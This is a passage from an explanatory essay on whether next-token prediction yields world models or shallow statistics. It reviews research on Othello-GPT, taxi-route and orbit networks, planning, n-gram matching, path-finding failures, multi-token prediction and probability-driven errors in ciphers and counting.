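Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had done so badly. The probes had been trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, but the network represents whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This suits the task, because in those terms the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. A disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next, so a weighted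 sum of the network's activity can't reliably identify black discs. Linear probes for black and white reached 75 percent accuracy at best, while linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6 percent. Adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity was then enough to change a disc's owner, and the predictions matched the altered board with 0.10 errors per position.

However, the network doesn't rely on the board alone. From about the middle of the game, it often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the complete board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suspect it uses simpler rules late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Even in late positions, changing the represented board still changed the network's predictions, so it seems to combine a world model with shortcuts.

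Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next token, so it is a counterexample to the claim that this objective always produces shallow statistics. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the moves fully determine the board and the random training games cover a wide range of possibilities. When Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a much smaller set of human championship games, its top choice was an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time, and the better probes were wrong on more than 9 percent of squares.

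### Places and positions in language models

It is harder to show that a network trained on ordinary text has a world model. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that language models contain linear representations of where places are and when events happened. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg caution that these may not count as learned. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map, presumably because people tend to mention nearby places together. A probe could therefore recover locations from a network that encodes little more than those counts.

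This makes the map weaker evidence against the sceptics, but it also shows that shallow statistics can contain more information about the world than the word "shallow" suggests. Researchers could test whether a model uses such a map by shifting a city's represented position and checking whether the model's answers about distances, neighbouring towns and local time all change to match.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied space on a smaller scale. They gave Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of a world model, because the sentences already state the relation in words such as *above*.

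The geometry of the representations is more informative. If the model arranges spatial relations like directions in space, its pattern of activity for "above and right" should point the same way as the sum of its patterns for "above" and "right". In the model's full activity, the two were 67 degrees apart, which is a real resemblance because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The angle was 7 degrees after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activity to three dimensions, but that reduction leaves out much of what the patterns contain.

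They also report that adding a relation's pattern to the model's activity pushes its output towards that relation. But they counted an intervention as successful if the matching word appeared, so the pattern for "above" might make the model write *above* without changing any scene it represents.

An earlier experiment, described by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, is closer to the Othello work. Researchers gave a language model English descriptions of a series of actions in a restricted setting and found signs that it represented the resulting situation. The probes did much better than chance but were far from perfect, and nothing suggested that the representation helped with text on other subjects. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a local world model and suspect that general-purpose systems contain nothing broader.

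### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, which they represented as having 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "N NW E". They trained some networks only on shortest routes, some on slightly varied shortest routes, and others on random walks through the streets.

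Between 96 and 99 percent of the networks' routes were valid, and 97 percent of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, but legal predictions can be easy to make. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

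They therefore devised stricter tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The compression score measures how well a network's output fits this rule, and a perfect map would score 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, the one trained on shortest paths 0.10, and the one trained on varied shortest paths 0.05.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. To fit its routes together, they had to add flyovers and streets labelled northwest that ran east. When they instead took correct routes and inserted random errors at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

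This conclusion held for two years, until *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) found an accurate map inside the same random-walk network. The researchers could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from the network's internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. A linear probe could also identify which intersection a turn would lead to for 89.2 percent of the street connections they tested.

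The network uses this map to choose turns. Beckmann and colleagues replaced the network's representation of its position with that of another intersection one move from the destination, then checked whether the network chose the correct turn for the new position. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the trials.

They traced the bad directions to the network losing track of its location. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long route, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a different one can dominate. When they strengthened the correct pattern throughout a route, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These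 errors cluster in particular conditions, which plausibly explains why they distorted the reconstructed map more than randomly scattered errors did.

Beckmann and colleagues found very little of a map in the other two networks. The last column of the table gives the share of intersections they could identify with at least 90 percent accuracy. The detour column, from the 2024 study, gives the share of routes that stayed valid when random legal turns replaced a tenth of the network's own.

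| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with detours | Identifiable intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest paths | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Without detours, all three networks gave good directions. The two trained on shortest paths represented the direction of the destination, which helps a driver choose among turns but is much less than a map. A sceptic would be largely right about these two networks but wrong about the third, which was trained on random walks. All three had the same objective, so the objective can't explain the difference. The variety of the routes probably can, although the random-walk network also saw about three times as many routes as the one trained on varied shortest paths.

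Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistency in large language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of partial clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. A score like this shows that a model doesn't reliably use an internal representation of the seats, but given the taxi result, we can't conclude from the score alone that the model lacks one.

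### Orbits without gravity

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity. They compared the question to the step from Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, to Isaac Newton, who explained them by a force that falls with the square of the distance. Kepler's description predicts where a planet will be, but only Newton's law applies to problems beyond orbits.

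The network was trained on simulated solar systems and accurately predicted the paths of planets in systems outside its training data. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using a small number of examples. If its predictions already relied on Newton's law, it should have needed little further training to predict other forces correctly. Instead it produced a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The researchers concluded that it had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks.

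Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that one reason was how the data was encoded. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear estimate of a token's position accounted for only 86 percent of the variation in true positions. A network that represents position this imprecisely can't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

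Liu and colleagues then gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a long stretch of the orbit to look back on, the networks behaved like Kepler and fitted an ellipse to it. When Liu and colleagues let them see only the most recent positions, the networks represented Newtonian forces. Over a short time step, two positions and the force are enough:

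next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration points towards the sun and is four times weaker at twice the distance. A network given only a short piece of the orbit can't fit the whole ellipse well, so calculating the acceleration helps.

Predicting numbers instead of tokens changed the objective, but shortening the network's context did not, and it was enough to make the network calculate forces instead of fitting ellipses. Both methods predict orbits well, so we can't tell from a low loss which one a network has learned. The same is true of other mechanisms that give the same predictions. Fitting an ellipse also requires a representation of the orbit's shape, so it isn't shallow statistics. The original network's failure to find Newton's law therefore shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee the deepest explanation, but not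 that prediction leads only to surface patterns.

### How training reaches facts that the next token doesn't need

Many squares on an Othello board have no effect on the next move, yet Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict the next token, represents them too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why by following the signal that adjusts the network's parameters.

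Consider the network's internal activity just after the tenth move of a game. Training can shape it by three routes:

- Through the immediate next token. If the activity leads to a bad prediction of move 11, training changes the parameters that produced it.
- Through later tokens. When the network predicts move 20, attention can look back at the activity from move 10. If better information there would have improved that later prediction, training changes the parameters that produced it.
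- Through shared parameters. The network uses the same parameters at every move. If it learns to track a square at move 30, where the square matters, it will tend to track that square at move 10 as well, where it doesn't.

Rofin and colleagues prove that these three contributions add up to the whole training signal. To measure them, they trained a small Othello network and fitted probes to the finished version. They then repeated the training exactly, recording at each step how much each contribution moved the network towards its final representation of each square. They counted an occupied square as relevant if changing its owner would change which moves were legal. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for each contribution.

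| Route | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate next token | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later tokens | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared parameters | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For irrelevant squares, the immediate next token made no detectable contribution, but the other two routes did, with shared parameters contributing more. Probes could therefore read irrelevant squares, but at every layer they read them less accurately than relevant ones. These results come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

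Rofin and colleagues didn't test the taxi or orbit networks, but their account fits both. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to treat different boards alike if they allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network gives similar patterns to intersections with the same exits, and that a smaller version of it learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell the intersections apart. Knowing the exits helps predict the immediate next token. Knowing the exact intersection mostly helps with predictions later in the route, so the training signal for learning it is less direct. In the orbit network, predicting even later positions didn't require calculating the force, because the shape of the orbit was enough.

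A network may need the training signal from later tokens to learn a task. In one artificial task, a network reads a random string and must then write the symbol that most often followed the letter A. Detecting that the previous symbol was an A doesn't help the network predict the next symbol in the string, which is random, but it needs that information later to write the answer. Networks trained without the signal from later tokens never learned the task.

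Rofin and colleagues did the same with tiny language models trained on simple children's stories. The blocked models could still look back at earlier words, but training no longer adjusted the activity at those words to help predict later ones. Their loss was 3.29, against 2.53 for ordinary models. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 27 and 13. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on the blocked models, so the extra loss didn't come from failing to learn simple grammar. In the ordinary models, the training signal from later words contributed to a representation of how far the story had progressed.

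"It is only trained to predict the next token" is misleading even as a description of pretraining, because each token's score also helps shape what the network computes at earlier tokens.

### Planning ahead

This raises the question of whether language models plan what they write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it write a second line to rhyme. Patterns for the words *rabbit* and *habit* were active before the model had written any of the second line, which it ended with *rabbit*. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in *habit*, and when they added a pattern for *green*, the line ended in *green*. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, so the model must have been using the chosen word to construct the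 line.

Other evidence suggests that such preparation is often a side effect. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations for why a network's activity at one token contains information about later ones. With "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help predict later tokens. With "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too. For example, knowing that a text is a recipe helps to predict both the next word and the word five places later.

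Wu and colleagues trained models with the signal from later tokens blocked and found little pre-caching in small language models such as GPT-2, but it became more important in larger ones. Rofin and colleagues examined thousands of patterns in Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The patterns with the most delayed effects were slightly less useful than the others for predicting words up to five places ahead. This favours breadcrumbs, because those patterns should have been the most useful if pre-caching explained how the model anticipates later words.

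That is consistent with the large effect of blocking later tokens on the children's stories, because a model can prepare information for later use without choosing later words. For example, it can store the fact that the previous symbol was an A without planning what to write.

The rhyme study conflicts with these results less than it appears to. Rofin and colleagues measured an average over many patterns in ordinary text, while the Anthropic researchers chose a task in which the end of a line constrains everything before it. Their model was also more capable than Gemma 2 and had been through post-training. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the task matters. Networks' activity carried information mainly about the next few tokens on text generated from an artificial grammar, but it carried a good deal about later tokens on a path-finding task.

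The two explanations also concern why training produced a representation, whereas the interventions show what the model does with it. Human poets often choose a rhyme and then write towards it, so the rhyme word affects even the first word of their line. Settling on *rabbit* early could therefore benefit a network just by helping it predict that first word. The representation would then be a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' sense, but the model would still be using it as a plan.

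### Where a line ends

Some text, such as old emails and printed documents, is wrapped to a fixed line width. Predicting the line breaks is a simple next-token task, but the text doesn't state the width, and tokens don't show how many letters they contain. Suppose each line holds up to 40 characters, the current one contains 36, and the next word is *yellow*. The word won't fit, so the next token should be a line break. To predict this, a model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters so far, and estimate the length of the next word.

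Counts of recent words are nearly useless for predicting line breaks, because a line can end after almost any word. If lines average eight words, a predictor that ignores the current line's length can do no better than assign a probability of about 1/8 to a break after each word. Its average loss on line breaks is then 0.54 bits per word. A predictor that tracks the line's length can avoid most of that loss.

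The mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude in 2025 does keep count, using the winding curves described earlier. Astral Codex Ten explains that the model compares the count with the expected line length by rotating these curves, because it can't simply subtract one internal number from another.

The line is a very small world, but its state is hidden from the model, as the colours on an Othello board are. Training to predict a routine formatting detail was enough to produce a geometric procedure for measuring the page.

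## Where shallow statistics suffice and where the objective shows in behaviour

Much ordinary text is so predictable that a table of word counts often gives the same next word as a neural network. Networks trained on next-token prediction have also failed at tasks that look easy, sometimes in ways that researchers had predicted from the objective. Both findings support the sceptic's view, and some of the evidence for them is strong.

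### Matching a transformer with word counts

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4, and measured how often simple counting rules matched its predictions. Each of the 378 rules forms a pattern from up to seven preceding tokens by keeping each token, dropping it, or replacing it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule then counts what followed that pattern in the training text. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed that exact phrase, while another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog".

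For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule and the model had the same top choice 78 percent of the time, or 79 percent with a different measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68 percent. In one story, the next word after "Roxy loved to" was *climb*, but the model and the closest rule both predicted *play*.

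Picking the rule after seeing the model's output makes agreement much easier, as the results for smaller sets of rules show.

| Rules available | Same top choice as the model |
|---|---|
| One rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest match of up to seven tokens | 56.7% |
| The closest of the rules that use the last one to seven tokens | 65.6% |
| The same, with the option of dropping tokens | 71.1% |
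| The same, with wildcards too | 78.0% |

Only the top row describes a predictor that could work on its own. The other rows leave out how the right rule is chosen each time, which may be most of the computation. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions of the model's predictions, not explanations. Someone who understood the story might also have guessed that Roxy loved to play, so agreement with a counting rule doesn't show that the model counts.

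Still, a fixed table matches this model's predictions on more than half of all tokens, so a sensible continuation of a simple story is little evidence that a model does anything beyond counting.

Nguyen thinks the best current models go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers do worse than counting methods at learning n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities. This is some evidence that a transformer isn't basically a table of counts, since such a table should do very well at this task.

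### Simple statistics first

Nguyen also tracked how closely the model's predictions matched the counting rules during training. Early on, the match improved. Later it worsened for rules that use four tokens or fewer, but kept improving for rules that use six or seven.

Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They built artificial data that matched only the simplest statistics of the real data. Networks did well on it early in training and then lost that ability. Language models also showed signs of learning simple statistics first, in their case n-gram frequencies.

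For part of its training, a language model resembles the sceptic's description, much as the modular addition network began by memorising answers. But we can't infer the mechanism it ends up with from the order in which it learns, because a table with a longer window would also move away from the short rules.

Training can even move a model back towards lookup. When Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same stories ten times, it began to memorise long passages. Its predictions from short passages then got worse, even on stories it had trained on.

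### Arithmetic from partial rules

One of the sceptic's best cases is how language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues looked for the components that produce the answers to short sums. They found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. Together, these rules of thumb accounted for most of the models' accuracy, though no single neuron works out the sum.

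Suppose the sum is 36 + 59. If one group of neurons favours answers from 90 to 99 and another favours answers that end in 5, only 95 gets support from both. This method has no general procedure for carrying digits, and it can fail where the rules overlap too little. But its rules use the sizes and last digits of numbers rather than a list of remembered sums. Each rule can fairly be called shallow, but the method as a whole is not well described as statistics about which tokens occur together.

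In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who studied rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku found a tidier method for the same kind of sum. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. The rules of thumb may be closer to the trigonometric method found in GPT-J than they appear, since a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 could be detecting a position on a circle with ten places.

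### A path that training fails to find

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task that next-token training fails to teach, although it is easy to describe. Several separate paths lead out from one starting node, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. Here is a small example with two paths:

4 → 12 → 6 → 59

4 → 31 → 8 → 27

The model receives the links in random order (6→59, 4→31, 12→6, 8→27, 4→12, 31→8), then the start (4) and the goal (59). It should answer with the path 4, 12, 6, 59. The labels and the order of the links change with every graph, so memorising earlier answers doesn't help.

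The easy way to solve this is to work backwards. The node before 59 is 6, the node before 6 is 12, and 12 follows the start, so the first step must be 12. But training supplies the correct path up to each step, so the network has a much easier method for every step except the first.

| Correct path so far | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Trace the path back from 59 |
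| 4, 12 | 6 | Find the link that starts with 12 and copy its other end |
| 4, 12, 6 | 59 | Find the link that starts with 6 and copy its other end |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying method the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The network quickly learns to copy. After that, the loss on the later nodes is almost zero, so they contribute almost nothing to training.

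The network can then learn to plan only from predicting the first step, which provides a weak training signal. Predicting that step requires a chain of look-ups, and one wrong look-up makes the answer no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four look-ups, only one of the 10,000 combinations would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the length of the path.

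Networks trained until they fitted all 200,000 training graphs did poorly on new graphs of the same shape. Their accuracy was about 50 percent with two paths, 20 percent with five and 10 percent with ten, which is what guessing the first step would give. A pretrained GPT-2 also failed, as did Mamba, which is not a transformer.

Further tests supported their explanation:

- When they supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal. This is what copying predicts.
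- When they trained the networks to write the path backwards, from goal to start, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent on most graphs.
- When they replaced the correct path so far with dummy tokens, so that there was nothing to copy, the larger GPT-2 solved several kinds of graph almost perfectly. Smaller networks mostly still failed.
- When they trained GPT-2 to predict only the first step, it still guessed. Copying therefore does its damage by using up the later steps, which could otherwise have helped the network learn the first.

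The backwards version uses the same loss as the forwards one, and planning gives a lower loss than guessing. With two paths, a network that guesses the first step has a loss of 1 bit on that step, while a network that plans has a loss of zero. Gradient descent still fails to find the planning solution.

This fits the earlier finding that later tokens help shape what a network computes at earlier ones. Here, copying makes the later tokens so easy to predict that they no longer affect the earlier computation.

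Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem arises in stories. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him and later reveals that he was a double agent. The writer had to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal, but a model given the betrayal can predict much of the revelation from it. The model might therefore never learn to prepare for a twist. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

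### Small changes and larger models

Small changes to training can prevent this failure. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the task learnable by hiding or replacing some of the preceding nodes in the training input, while still training a small transformer to predict the next token. In the example above, when 12 is hidden, the network has to find 6 by looking for the node before 59. That is the first part of the backward search, so the network can learn the search a piece at a time. It also helped to keep each path's links in order, while still mixing them with the links of other paths.

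Frydenlund concludes that the wider claims about planning are unfounded, or at least extremely limited. That seems right about the claim that next-token prediction can't teach this task at all. But the fixes worked less well as the graphs grew, and the original version remained unlearnable even on graphs with nine nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan had also allowed for special workarounds.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested newer models, asking only for the first step and not letting them write out any reasoning beforehand. The table shows how many links away the goal could be before a model no longer reliably beat chance.

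| Model | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with a few examples in its prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's limit is consistent with the original result, since Bachmann and Nagarajan tested no paths shorter than four links. The transformer first learned to name any node next to the start, and then either learned the backward search or memorised the training graphs.

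The larger models could also carry out a method over distances at which they failed to discover it. Models trained on goals six, seven or eight links away never did better than guessing, but models trained on goals five links away could then solve some that were eight away. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved paths of twenty links after only twenty updates to their parameters. The limit therefore applies to what a network discovers and does internally before it writes anything, and a reasoning model can get around it by writing intermediate steps.

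Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising exception in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained a network to memorise the links of one enormous graph, in both directions, instead of listing the links in the prompt. They also trained it on complete paths to some of the goals. The network could then write paths to goals whose complete paths it had never seen, including the difficult first step.

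The network had given each node an internal representation that reflected its distance from other nodes, including nodes it had never seen together. The more obvious way to store links is a table of which node follows which, but finding a path in a table takes a chain of look-ups. With the network's representation, choosing the first step was more like heading towards a landmark. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that this arrangement develops even when it is no more compact than a table and harder to find. The evidence so far comes from artificial graphs, but it is a clear case of a network learning something about the whole graph when it only had to memorise pairs of nodes.

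### Predicting several tokens at once

A more direct remedy is to change the objective. In multi-token prediction, the network has to predict the next k tokens from the same preceding text, and its loss is the average over all of them:

loss = −(1/k) × [log₂ p(next token) + log₂ p(token after that) + … ]

With k = 1 this is ordinary next-token prediction. With k = 2, the network in the example has to predict both 12 and 6 when it has seen only the start of the path. It can't copy 6 from the link that starts with 12, because it hasn't seen 12 yet. But it can find 6 by looking for the node before the goal, and then find 12 with one more look-up.

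Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that training a transformer to predict one extra token raised its accuracy from 50 percent to 100 percent on graphs with two paths. In a simplified two-layer transformer, they showed that the extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the node that leads to it.

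Avoiding the copying shortcut can't fully explain the advantage of multi-token training. Huang and colleagues also used tree-shaped graphs that branch at every step, so the correct path so far is never enough to determine the next node. Next-token training began to work on these graphs and improved with more data, but multi-token training was still better in most settings. They also tested two puzzles that require working out most of the solution before writing the first token.

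| Puzzle | Next token only | Next seven tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT: choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds | 10.4% | 87.5% |

After training, all these networks generated one token at a time, so the sceptic is right that the choice of objective can greatly affect the mechanism. These experiments are much better evidence for this than the simplicity of the next-token objective, because they compare networks trained on different objectives. Multi-token prediction also complicates the first step of the sceptic's argument, since developers have adopted it in some leading models, including DeepSeek-V3.

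The benefit of multi-token prediction varies. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that, with the largest training set, the best variant raised accuracy from 77.9 percent to 85.7 percent on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several multi-token methods made networks significantly worse at predicting the next token. It proposes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and this method solved the path task almost perfectly.

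Training a network to predict further ahead can also teach it false transitions. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D, which appears in neither route. C and D both lead to E, so training the model to predict E from A partly credited D as well as C.

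### Errors predicted from the objective

The most successful argument from the training objective concerns models' errors. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that next-word prediction affects how models perform even on tasks that seem unrelated to it. ("Autoregression" here means predicting each word from the ones before it.) They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks with only one correct answer, where probability shouldn't matter.

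Their main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode a message, a system that works with probabilities should prefer the answer with the highest score:

score = P(coded message, given the answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But if the decoding leaves some letters uncertain, a familiar sentence can score higher than the correct one.

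GPT-4 decoded *chanted* as *changed* in a coded message that read "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Suppose the letters favoured *chanted* by 20 to 1, but *changed* was 1,000 times more likely in such a sentence. The combined odds would favour *changed* by 50 to 1. If the letters had favoured *chanted* by a million to one, the combined odds would have favoured *chanted* by 1,000 to 1. A preference for probable text therefore does less harm as a model gets better at decoding.

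McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the most probable sentences correctly but only 13 percent of the least probable. On a counting task, models often did best when the answer was a multiple of ten, which appears in text more often than neighbouring numbers.

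"Embers of Autoregression" also predicted that common tasks would be easier than rare ones of the same difficulty. Internet forums often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. GPT-4 decoded text correctly at least half the time for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and less than 3 percent of the time for every other shift. Its wrong answers were sometimes famous quotations, including Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Models were also better at converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

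A person who knew how to decode one shift could decode them all, so these results are good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't reliably using the general method. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) later gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. The model scored almost perfectly, so it could evidently do the underlying arithmetic. When it wrote out its working on the letter version, its accuracy reflected a mixture of memorisation, the probability of the answer, and genuine but error-prone reasoning.

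McCoy and colleagues argue that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do the harder ones. They also expect that any system that models the probabilities of text would be sensitive to the probability of its answers, so the pattern isn't specific to next-token prediction. They didn't test people in the same settings, and people also find familiar sentences easier.

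These errors have been compared to human back pain. Our ancestors walked on four legs, and walking upright strains the spine we inherited from them. From this history we can predict where people are likely to have trouble, but not how far they can walk. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the approach as computational-level analysis, which studies the problem a system solves. Such analysis can suggest where to look for errors, but it doesn't show which mechanism produces them.

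### Ciphers and counting in reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. The sensitivity to probability that it acquired from predicting text had apparently survived post-training.

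The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, the model was better at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse order when every word began with *i*. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, which is the more common task, even though it did both almost perfectly.

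Much stronger models have since replaced o1-preview, so its error rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. Newer models still fail at some simple tasks, though. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of letter *a*'s separated by commas. The typical model was usually right up to about 50 items, and the best one up to 627. Turning reasoning on made no difference for the typical model, although it used over 200 times as many tokens.

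Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, as the argument from next-word prediction would suggest, but Dai and Fan also found errors that the argument explains less well. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often short by exactly 100. A preference for common numbers doesn't obviously explain why it would answer 237 when the count is 337. The model made the same mistake when it had to write its answer in words, so the mistake doesn't come from how numerals are written.

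Dai and Fan then probed six models with public weights. Past the point where a model's answers became unreliable, probe readings from its early layers still rose with the true number of items, but were no longer precise enough to give the exact count. In the last layer, the readings fell as the true number rose. The models had kept some information about the count but failed to turn it into a reliable answer, which nobody could have learned from the objective or the wrong answers alone.
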